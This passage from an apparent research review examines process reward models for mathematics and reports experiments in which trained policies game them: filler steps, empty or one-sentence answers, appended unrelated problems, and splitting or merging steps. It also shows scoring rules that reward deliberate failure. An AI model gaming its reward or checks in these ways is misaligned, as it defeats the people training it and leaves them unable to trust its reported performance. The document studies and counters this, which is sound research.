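The link to the outcome was not enough by itself when the PRM chose among finished solutions. Without the labels for the first error, accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, so the PRM was increasingly picking solutions it scored too highly. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

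## What policies do when trained on step scores

Before training a policy, a designer can edit finished solutions and check whether their scores move in the right direction. These tests need few resources, but they find only the weaknesses somebody thought to look for. Training searches much more widely, because the policy writes many thousands of solutions and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

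### Tests on edited solutions

Gao and colleagues padded solutions by adding empty steps such as "Step done." and "Step end.", repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, solutions with empty steps or a repeated middle step received far higher rewards than the originals. Clip and Delta, the corrections described in the previous section, capped the reward from this padding. Under Clip, adding more repeats lowered the total reward.

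Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, built a larger set of edits called PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o change ProcessBench solutions in eight ways. Four of the changes leave the mathematics alone, so the score should stay the same. The other four introduce an error or break the link between the solution and its question, so the score should fall. Tiwari and colleagues tested the Qwen PRM from the calibration tests, which looks for wrong steps, and a Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success. Both have 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average change in score.

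| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The figures for mismatched questions are doubtful because the paper's text describes the opposite pattern, in which Skywork's score usually falls by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changes.

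Both PRMs passed the style tests, including the two on verbosity. Tiwari and colleagues conclude from the uneven results on the other edits that PRMs detect fluent writing rather than sound logic. That seems too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell by about 0.8 when the solution used the wrong numbers or an unfounded assumption. But deleting the question barely changed its score. A PRM that scores each step on whether it is correct in itself may give a high score to a true statement unrelated to the problem.

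Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, automated the search for damaging edits. They started with correct solutions to grade-school problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and added or altered other text. An edit counted as an exploit if it raised the score. They sorted edits into 25 categories, by type and size, and kept the most successful edit in each. A search that kept only the best edit overall would tend to return many versions of the same trick.

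Using the Qwen PRM and the mean step score, the search found 44 exploits on 107 problems, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294. It found only one exploit using the lowest step score. On MATH500 problems, it found 41 exploits with the mean and 19 with the lowest score, but none of the 19 raised the score by more than about 0.02. Padding was responsible for the exploits. In a control experiment where every edit made the final answer wrong, meaningless padding produced 47 exploits under the mean, while dropping steps or corrupting the arithmetic produced none. A second PRM, from the RLHFlow project, gave hundreds of score increases, all of 0.005 or less.

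Shihab and Afrin prove that a designer can repair the exploits in nearly all categories and still leave a severe one. The share of repaired categories limits the average severity and the number of categories that can still contain a serious exploit, but not the severity of the worst one. In a simulation with 576 categories, repairing 96% of them left a weakness 62% as severe as the original worst, and repairing all but one left a weakness 15% as severe. The worst case matters for training because a policy that finds the one remaining weakness can use it in every solution.

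A worst-case guarantee needs a measure of distance between edits. Suppose every possible edit lies within distance $r$ of one that the designer has tested, and the gain in score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If no tested edit gains more than $\varepsilon$, then no edit at all can gain more than

$$\varepsilon+Lr.$$

Shihab and Afrin don't claim to have such a distance for written solutions, and their 25 categories are too coarse to provide one.

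The same gap between typical and worst cases appeared when they tried to repair the Qwen PRM. They fine-tuned it on exploits from half the problems and attacked it again on the other half. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run, but the largest gain fell only from 0.333 to about 0.2. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen edits worked at least as well, so the benefit came from training on damaging examples, not from the search.

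### Padding

In 2024, Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model. Every run used the outcome reward, and most added scores from a reward model. The table gives accuracy on the 5,000 competition problems of the MATH test set. For greedy accuracy, the policy always outputs its most probable next token, and for sampled accuracy, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

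| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus an outcome reward model's score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus the sum of step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
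| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Adding the raw step scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half its starting level within one epoch. Normalising the scores delayed the damage by a few epochs but didn't prevent it.

The trained policy learned to write filler. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps contained only an emoji or a word such as "ready" or "nothing", and those shown scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146.42. Each step could add at most 1 and a correct answer 5, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps. Even the lowest-scoring filler added to the total, and very short steps added the most for a given solution length because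 more of them fit.

The PRM's score of 0.98 for the early filler may have been an accurate forecast of the label. Gao and colleagues used the any-of-8 label, with rollouts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a larger model that could probably solve an easy problem after a step containing only "Understand pattern". The reward failed because it counted the same high chance of success again at every step.

Clip and Delta removed the damage but added little further improvement. The gain from 30.6% to 31.4% is 43 of the 5,000 problems. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six policies, the corrected step scores changed greedy accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points relative to the outcome reward alone, and raised sampled accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

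### Stopping before the answer

Cheng and colleagues trained policies on about 8,000 competition problems with a PRM fitted to Lightman's human labels. They compared training on the sum of the step scores with PURE, their method based on the lowest step score. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics.

Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at the 25th update, even when the reward included some checked answers. By the 80th update, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Training on the lowest score was stable for more than 200 updates. At about update 270, the policy's success rate on the training problems fell sharply while its reward from the PRM rose. Cheng and colleagues saw such a collapse in every PURE run that used the PRM as the only source of reward.

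They describe three kinds of failure. One is planning without solving, which the sum encourages. Asked to evaluate an expression of three trigonometric fractions, the policy wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use. The last step was to add up the results, but the policy never calculated anything.

Another failure is to write the whole solution as a single step. It came from the baseline, the typical reward that a training algorithm subtracts to decide whether a solution did better or worse than usual. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step in other solutions to the same problem. If that average is $b$, a solution with $n$ steps and a total reward of $R$ gets credit of

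$$R-nb.$$

With $R=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, a six-step solution gets no credit and a one-step solution gets 0.5. The software split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, the policy had to find the median to the base of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It placed the corners at the wrong coordinates and answered √545 instead of 30, all in one long step for the PRM to judge. Cheng and colleagues stopped the policy from merging steps by using a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

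The third failure, and the most common one when the PRM was the only source of reward, was to write almost nothing. The policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer blank. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a good solution could follow it. The PRM scores each step using only the problem and the text up to that point, so "Thank you." gets the same score whether or not anything follows. A real solution has many steps, any of which might score badly, so a single harmless remark can easily have a higher minimum step score.

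Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable with PRMs that read from left to right and output a number at each step. They suggest a generative PRM, a language model that writes out its judgement. Another possible remedy is to mark the end of the solution in the PRM's input and train the PRM on solutions that end too soon.

Some collapses in Cheng and colleagues' experiments involved padding instead. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined checked answers with doubled PRM rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions, which the checker marked correct because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. They then withheld the outcome reward from repetitive solutions, which they detected by looking for repeated strings of text, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

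### One safe sentence

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM as the only source of reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the last score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM in one run and the lowest score from the Qwen PRM in another.

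With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked like serious mathematics but were wrong. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no errors, so an error detector would not mark it down.

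The tests on edited solutions had shown no sign of this. The Qwen PRM had passed the verbosity tests, and so had a larger version of the Skywork PRM. Shihab and Afrin had searched for ways to exploit the Qwen PRM on grade-school problems and found almost none when the reward was the lowest step score, the rule Tiwari and colleagues used. Both sets of tests covered solutions that were rewritten, corrupted or padded, but not responses that stop after the opening sentence.

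To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, leaving the mathematics unchanged. The average score was 0.246 for the policy before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. The share of the gain that disappeared with the original wording was therefore

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}\approx 43\%.$$

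The other 57% survived rewording, but that isn't evidence of better reasoning, because it could come from any content the PRM overrates, such as advanced-looking methods applied to the wrong problem. The 43% is also uncertain, because Tiwari and colleagues don't report how rewording changes this PRM's scores for the untrained policy. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller PRM behaves similarly, training made the policy's scores depend far more on wording than those of ordinary solutions do. This would explain how a PRM can pass a rewording test and still reward a policy for its style.

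AIME problems are extremely hard for a model of this size. If almost none of the sampled solutions are correct, there is little to reinforce, even with a perfect judge. The experiment shows that the reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but it's a poor test of whether these PRMs could help a policy that sometimes succeeds.

### Splitting and merging steps

Generative PRMs read the whole solution before judging it, which should make an empty answer easier to catch. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such PRMs without human labels or checked answers. A language model judged every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The most successful PRM explained its reasoning before judging each step and ended with a verdict on the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO.

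Their policies exploited the reward differently when it was the final verdict alone. They would try the problem, then add an unrelated problem they could solve, along with its solution. The PRM judged the added problem and approved the whole response. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on new problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding only responses that contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

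They also tried several ways of adding the step judgements to the reward. One formula was

$$0.4\times\frac{\text{steps judged correct}}{\text{all steps}}+0.6\times\text{verdict},$$

where the verdict is 1 or 0. The policy responded by splitting its work into smaller steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270, breaking simple additions into several parts. The benefit looks tiny. If the PRM marks one step as wrong in either case, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by about 0.011. But GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards within the group. When all the solutions to a problem receive the same verdict, the share of correct steps is the only thing left that varies, and the division magnifies small differences.

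A formula from earlier work had the opposite effect. In a solution with $K$ steps, it gave each correct step a reward of $1/K$ and each incorrect step $-1/K$, then subtracted the average step reward across all solutions. Suppose this average is 0.1. Each step of a flawless ten-step solution then gets $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$, while a flawless one-step solution gets $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The policy soon put entire solutions into one step. Much as in Cheng's experiment, this happened because the calculation subtracts a fixed amount for every step. The same PRM encouraged a policy to write 39 steps or just one, depending on the formula.

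A third method gave credit to a step only when the PRM's judgement of it agreed with the solution's overall result, so it left out the correct steps of poor solutions and the incorrect steps of good ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this too led to ever longer solutions. The PRM judged these poorly and marked very few steps as wrong, leaving little to filter. Even so, the method had the highest average accuracy of any reward tested on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, at 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict with format rules and 38.0% for the outcome reward.

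The comparison between the verdict and the outcome reward was broader, covering six benchmarks. Training on the verdict raised the policy's average accuracy from 34.5% to 47.4%, while training on the outcome reward raised it to 43.9%. The verdict was also ahead on all six when Rahman and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts per problem, so the difference doesn't depend on a few lucky answers. The verdict may have done better than a check of the answer alone because a judge that reads the reasoning can reject a correct answer reached by a faulty method. However, the verdict is a single score for a finished solution, so its success supports using PRMs to judge complete work more than it supports rewarding each step.

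### Later failures with unsupervised PRMs

The labels used to train the PRM also affect when and how a policy starts to exploit it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM with no human labels or checked answers. They showed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct several solutions at once, with marks indicating which steps were correct and where the first error was. They used the probability the model gave to these marks as a measure of how plausible they were, and trained the PRM to place the first error where the marks were most plausible. For comparison, they trained a second PRM from the same base model on the human labels for the same solutions.

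They then trained three policies with PURE, running each combination three times for up to 532 updates. The table shows roughly when the policies started to exploit the PRM, with the PRM as the only source of reward.

| Policy | PRM with human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Update 30 | Update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before update 50 | Not seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred updates | Not seen |

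Training with the human-label PRM produced the empty answers that Cheng and colleagues had described. An empty response scored about 0.65, more than any real attempt whose weakest step scored below that. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one sensible opening step and stopped. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that the equation splits into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, but solved neither. The response still scored 0.99. Gadetsky and colleagues call this failure milder, and the text is more sensible than an empty response, but it doesn't contain an answer either.

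The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training method. To separate these causes, Gadetsky and colleagues used the ordinary supervised method to train a third PRM on labels from the unsupervised method. The policy then wrote a complete solution as one long step, and the empty answers didn't reappear. This suggests that the pattern of labels determines which failure appears, but it doesn't explain why the human labels are more vulnerable.

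Skill at finding errors doesn't seem to explain it. The unsupervised PRM scored about 48 on ProcessBench, while Cheng and colleagues' PRM, trained on human labels, scored 57.5. The lowest-score rule also doesn't reliably delay failure until update 270. Gadetsky and colleagues used Cheng's code and the same kind of human labels, but their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs failed before update 50. They used a different PRM and, for runs without checked answers, twice the learning rate. Either difference might account for the earlier collapse.

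### Mixing in checked answers

Cheng and colleagues recommend adding a small number of checked answers. They used the PRM on all of their 8,000 problems and added an outcome reward on about 800. Training remained stable, and the policy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. They report averages of 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for outcome rewards on every problem, although the five scores they list for the PRM alone also average 48.3%.

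Almost all of this lead comes from one benchmark, a set of 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. The policy trained on the mixed reward solved 33 of them, and the policies trained on the other two rewards solved 24 each. On the remaining four benchmarks, the mixed reward was ahead by only about 0.6 points. The other two policies provide better evidence because the mixed reward's leads over outcome rewards, 3.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, were spread over several benchmarks. Policies trained with the PRM also learned faster, needing about 30% as many updates as the policy trained only on outcomes to reach the same accuracy on MATH500.

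Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same 10% mixture and found it much less dependable. With the human-label PRM, all three policies still learned to exploit the reward. In one run with checked answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so earlier than it had without them. Qwen2.5-7B also failed with both the unsupervised PRM and checked answers.

This result is less surprising given how little reward depended on correct answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, but only on the tenth of problems whose answers were checked, so a policy that stopped answering would lose at most 0.1 of reward per problem on average. If an empty response raises the PRM's part of the reward by more than that, the total reward goes up. The checked answers could still steer the policy away from empty responses before it learns how much reward they earn, but this depends partly on chance. Checking a larger share of answers,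 or giving them more weight, would increase the reward lost by not answering.

### How far the evidence goes

These experiments all trained Qwen models with at most 7 billion parameters on mathematics. They used only a few PRMs, several of them built from the same model family. Each failure could be much more or less common in other settings. The failures themselves are less likely to be specific to Qwen, because most of them follow from how the reward sums or averages scores, or from what input the PRM receives.

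Training on step scores can also improve a policy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training on the unsupervised PRM alone, compared with 43.2% after training on outcome rewards. But some of the published figures describe policies saved before a collapse. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version from each run, which they could identify only by testing on problems with known answers. When a policy began to exploit the reward, Gadetsky and colleagues used the last version from before that point. A designer without known answers could watch for a sudden drop in solution length, which accompanied many of these failures, but this would not catch the kind of elaborate wrong work that the Skywork PRM rewarded.

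Evidence from larger models is less direct. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, which learned from checked answers, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. A more capable policy may also exploit a flawed PRM more readily. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the human-label PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to exploit it much sooner than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but one comparison does not establish a trend.

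## Paying for the realised outcome

A step reward can depend on the final outcome as well as a PRM's forecast. A designer can wait until a program has checked the final answer, then reward each step according to how well the scores along the way predicted the result. Some prediction markets pay participants this way.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market in which people take turns improving a shared forecast. The market shows a current probability for some event, and anyone can replace it with a new one. After the outcome, each trader receives the score of her own report and pays the score of the report she replaced. If $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a trader who changes the forecast from $f_{t-1}$ to $f_t$ receives

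$$S(f_t,y)-S(f_{t-1},y).$$

She can't affect the score of the earlier report, so subtracting it doesn't change her best choice. If she believes the probability is $p$, her expected payment is highest at $f_t=p$, because $S$ is proper. This maximum is never negative, since she could leave the forecast unchanged and receive zero. Chen and Vaughan (2010) point out in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that this argument applies to a myopic trader, who considers only the payment for the current report. A trader who expects to report again may gain by hiding or delaying what she knows.

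When many people trade, each intermediate score appears once as a receipt and once as a payment, so the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[S(f_t,y)-S(f_{t-1},y)\big]=S(f_T,y)-S(f_0,y).$$

The sponsor of the market therefore pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. With the logarithmic rule and a starting forecast of one half, the sponsor can lose at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many people trade.

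The intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so padding that leaves the score unchanged adds no reward. But the final term stays in the total instead of dropping to zero, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

### Why the harmful step earns more

Suppose a designer applies Hanson's rule to the counting problem. The event is that the policy's final answer will be correct, and the forecasts are the scores of a perfect PRM. Step A raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7. Under the logarithmic rule it receives $\ln(0.7/0.4)=0.560$ if the policy succeeds and $\ln(0.3/0.6)=-0.693$ if it fails, so its expected payment is

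$$0.7\times0.560-0.3\times0.693=0.184.$$

Step B lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.1. Its expected payment is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}=0.226.$$

The step that ruins the solution receives a higher reward than the step that helps it. Under the Brier rule, both steps have an expected reward of 0.09, because the expected reward is the square of the change in probability. Both versions reward information about the outcome, and a step that makes failure nearly certain provides a lot of it.

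*Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) happens to use the same numbers in an example about a software company. A programmer moves the market's probability of a March release from 0.4 to 0.7 and expects to earn 0.1838. The payment is harmless because the example assumes he can't affect the release date, so he can earn it only through what he knows. A policy, however, can get the same reward by causing the failure that the PRM then forecasts.

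The PRM gives step C, the confident appeal to a formula, a score of 0.9, but the step succeeds only 20% of the time. Waiting for the outcome corrects this mistake, and the step's expected payment is −1.27. The rule penalises steps that the PRM misjudges, but not bad steps that the PRM judges correctly.

The incentive changes somewhat if the algorithm credits the policy with the sum of all the rewards in the chain. Suppose the PRM gives a finished solution a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the counting problem, the total is then $-\ln 0.4=0.92$ for a success and $-\ln 0.6=0.51$ for a failure, which favours success. On a problem that the policy solves 70% of the time, the totals are 0.36 for a success and 1.20 for a failure. The policy would therefore get more reward by failing the problems it usually solves.

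### Forecasting a fact that is already fixed

This problem goes away if the forecast concerns something the policy can't change. The correct answer to the counting problem was 47 before the policy wrote anything. The designer can therefore read off the probability that a language model gives to the answer 47 after each step, and pay for the change in its logarithm:

$$r_t=\ln P_t(47)-\ln P_{t-1}(47).$$

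This is Hanson's payment for a forecast over all possible answers, because the logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true answer. If $P_t(47)$ equals the policy's success probability, the reward is $\ln(0.7/0.4)=+0.56$ for step A and $\ln(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$ for step B. The designer needs the correct answer during training, as with the outcome reward.

Rewarding a policy for the likelihood of text it chooses is very different from rewarding it for the likelihood of a fixed correct answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a model that received a bonus when its response had a high likelihood under a reference model and also passed a check. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a rating of response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly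 repetitive. Repetition makes a response easier to predict, but it does not make a fixed correct answer more likely.

Several recent methods reward steps according to the probability of the correct answer, mostly in systems that search for documents over several turns. In *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), Wang takes this probability from the policy itself and reports higher accuracy and better data efficiency than strong baselines. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), IGPO rewards each turn before the last by the change in the correct answer's probability, adjusted for answer length, and the last turn receives the outcome reward. With the unadjusted probabilities from the counting problem, step A would receive +0.3 and step B −0.3.

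*CIGPO* (2026) uses the change in log-probability under a frozen copy of the model. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) applies the same logarithmic formula to 20 Questions, where the fixed fact is the secret word and each question earns the change in the model's log-probability for that word. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the answer's log-probability given the documents a search found with its average log-probability given random documents. A search that finds nothing useful should then earn about zero, even if having more text changes the model's confidence.

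This incentive depends on the correct answer. *InfoPO* (2026) instead bases the reward on how much an observation changes the model's next action. In the paper's checks, the largest rewards went to turns that mattered to the task, but the formula would also reward a misleading observation that changed the next action for the worse.

Ignoring falls in probability can also distort the reward. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives zero reward to steps that add no new information. If a rule of this kind measured each rise from the previous step, a policy could write step B for zero reward, then correct itself and earn $\ln(0.7/0.1)=1.95$. Writing step A directly would earn only 0.56. Measuring each rise from the highest probability so far prevents this, because returning to that level then earns nothing.

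Even without this flaw, these methods can miss the value of a step. Most of them measure the model's probability of giving the correct answer immediately, not its chance of getting there after more work. Choosing the right approach to a long calculation may barely change the immediate probability, so a reward for that step alone would give it little credit. Like the outcome reward, these methods fail to detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

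### Results with answer-likelihood rewards

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested the simplest version, which gives the whole solution one reward, $\ln P(a^\star)$, where $a^\star$ is the correct answer. The stepwise rewards add up to this reward minus a constant. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on two sets of mathematics problems and averaged the results over two runs. The table compares $\ln P(a^\star)$ with the ordinary outcome reward.

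| Policy and problems | Greedy, outcome reward | Greedy, log-probability | Sampled, outcome reward | Sampled, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3% | 37.9% | 38.6% | 25.8% |

Greedy accuracy was similar or better with the log-probability reward, but accuracy on sampled answers was 7 to 13 points lower. A proper scoring rule should have this effect. Suppose that, given the policy's reasoning, the right answer is 47 with probability 0.7 and 53 with probability 0.3. Under the logarithmic rule, expected reward is highest when the policy gives the answers those same probabilities. Greedy decoding then picks 47 and is right 70% of the time, while sampling is right only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time. The outcome reward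 pushes the policy to output 47 every time.

Rewarding the log-probability of the correct answer can also favour different reasoning from rewarding the outcome. Suppose one method always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and another gives it 0.99 in four attempts out of five and 0.01 in the fifth. The second method succeeds more often (79% of the time, compared with 60%), but its average log-probability is lower (−0.93, compared with −0.51). A policy that maximises the log-probability would choose the less successful method, so the reward isn't incentive-compatible. Using the probability itself as the reward avoids this, because it equals the expected outcome reward.

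However, the plain probability works poorly as a reward for long answers, since the chance of reproducing a whole proof word for word is practically zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained policies on reference proofs and other long answers, and those rewarded with the plain probability mostly learned little or nothing. The log-probability reward raised the likelihood of the reference answers, but the policies almost stopped reasoning. On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the result was no better than ordinary training on the answers without reasoning. On problems with short answers, the reasoning also became shorter at first but later recovered.

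Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation, but they found that, before training, longer reasoning was associated with a lower log-probability of the correct answer. The logarithm itself may contribute. In the counting problem, a policy that writes steps A and B equally often earns an average of $(0.56-1.39)/2=-0.41$ for its first step, even though the average probability of success stays at 0.4. Skipping the step would earn zero. The policy must learn to favour step A before reasoning earns more than skipping it, and on long answers it may learn to stop reasoning before then. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made performance worse.

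### Scoring beliefs before and after reasoning

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, come closest to using Hanson's payment as it stands. Their models choose between listed options, such as whether a company's policy requires it to approve, deny or escalate a request. A frozen copy of the model gives a probability to each option before the policy reasons and again after reading the reasoning. The reward, which they call RLCD², is

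$$S(p_{\text{after}},t)-S(p_{\text{before}},t)-0.0001\,\max(0,\,L-3072),$$

where $t$ is the correct option, $L$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens and $S$ is a proper scoring rule that puts extra weight on errors at high confidence. Since the correct option is fixed in advance, the policy has no way to profit from causing a failure.

The largest gains were in efficiency. The 9-billion-parameter model had often fallen into repetitive loops, and RLCD² raised the share of its reasoning that finished within the limit from 45.9% to 93.9%. Average length fell from 2,494 to 868 tokens, while accuracy on held-out questions was nearly unchanged (80.4% before, 80.5% after). On DecisionPivot, a benchmark of paired questions that differ in one decisive detail, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. That share fell slightly for the other two models, from 60.4% to 59.9%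 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 87.2% to 86.9% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

The proper score seems to have contributed little. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced it with random noise and kept the length penalty, almost all the reasoning still finished in time. Scoring the probabilities improved calibration more than rewarding accuracy alone, but only slightly in the final models. At 4 billion parameters, the calibration error fell from 9.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and a simple rescaling of the probabilities reduced the error to about 3 points for the models from both before and after training.

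RLCD² builds on an unpublished method from the company TypeSafe. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that when the labels are known, training directly on a proper loss reaches the same optimum as this kind of reinforcement learning, without the noise. That works for models that output probabilities straight away, but reinforcement learning is still useful for improving reasoning text that comes before the probabilities.

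### Adding correctness to the forecast

Damani and colleagues, whose policy states its confidence in its own answer, remove the incentive to fail by adding the outcome reward. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For a stated confidence of $q$, the reward is

$$y-(q-y)^2.$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

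The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence is $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. At that confidence, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 0.1 chance has 0.01. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favours calibrated confidence and, among calibrated answers, the one most likely to be correct.

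Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one breaks the second property. An honest policy then expects

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A policy whose best answer has a 0.4 chance of being right would expect −0.27, so it would do better to write an absurd answer, state zero confidence and receive 0. Giving correctness five times the weight shrinks the problem to answers with less than about a 2% chance, but no finite weight removes it. The theorem extends only to bounded scoring rules with enough weight on correctness. The Brier rule can fail as well. If its term counts double, an honest policy expects $2p^2-p$, and a deliberately wrong answer beats anything below 0.5.

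The theorem compares answers whose chances of being right are given. Reasoning also affects how well a policy can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and RLCR pays for that separately. Suppose a policy writes steps A and B equally often and then honestly states 0.7 or 0.1. It succeeds 40% of the time and expects

$$0.5\times0.49+0.5\times0.01=0.25.$$

Another method succeeds 45% of the time but gives no sign of which attempts are good, so its honest confidence is always 0.45 and its expected reward is only 0.20. If these were the only two methods available, the less accurate one would earn the higher expected reward. RLCR is therefore not incentive-compatible once the policy can choose how to reason, although the effect shrinks as the weight on correctness grows.

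In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. With the outcome reward alone, accuracy was 63.0% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 with RLCR.

The policy trained on the outcome reward had a Brier score of 0.37, which is what a policy with 63% accuracy would get by always giving a confidence of 1. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21. A constant confidence of 0.62 would have scored about 0.24, so most of the improvement came from no longer giving full confidence to every answer. The RLCR policy also learned to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones to some extent. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of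 the time, compared with 50% (chance) under the outcome reward.

The benefit partly carried over to six other benchmarks, where ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the outcome reward. A separate classifier, trained to predict which answers were right, had an ECE of 0.24 but required a second large model. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

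### Confidence in the reasoning and in several answers

RLCR asks only about the final answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also have the policy state a confidence $c_r$ that its reasoning is correct, alongside its confidence $c_a$ in the answer. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2\ \text{if the answer is right},\qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2\ \text{if it is wrong}.$$

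This reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. If a faulty argument reaches the right answer, the policy gets a higher reward by expressing as much confidence in the argument as in the answer.

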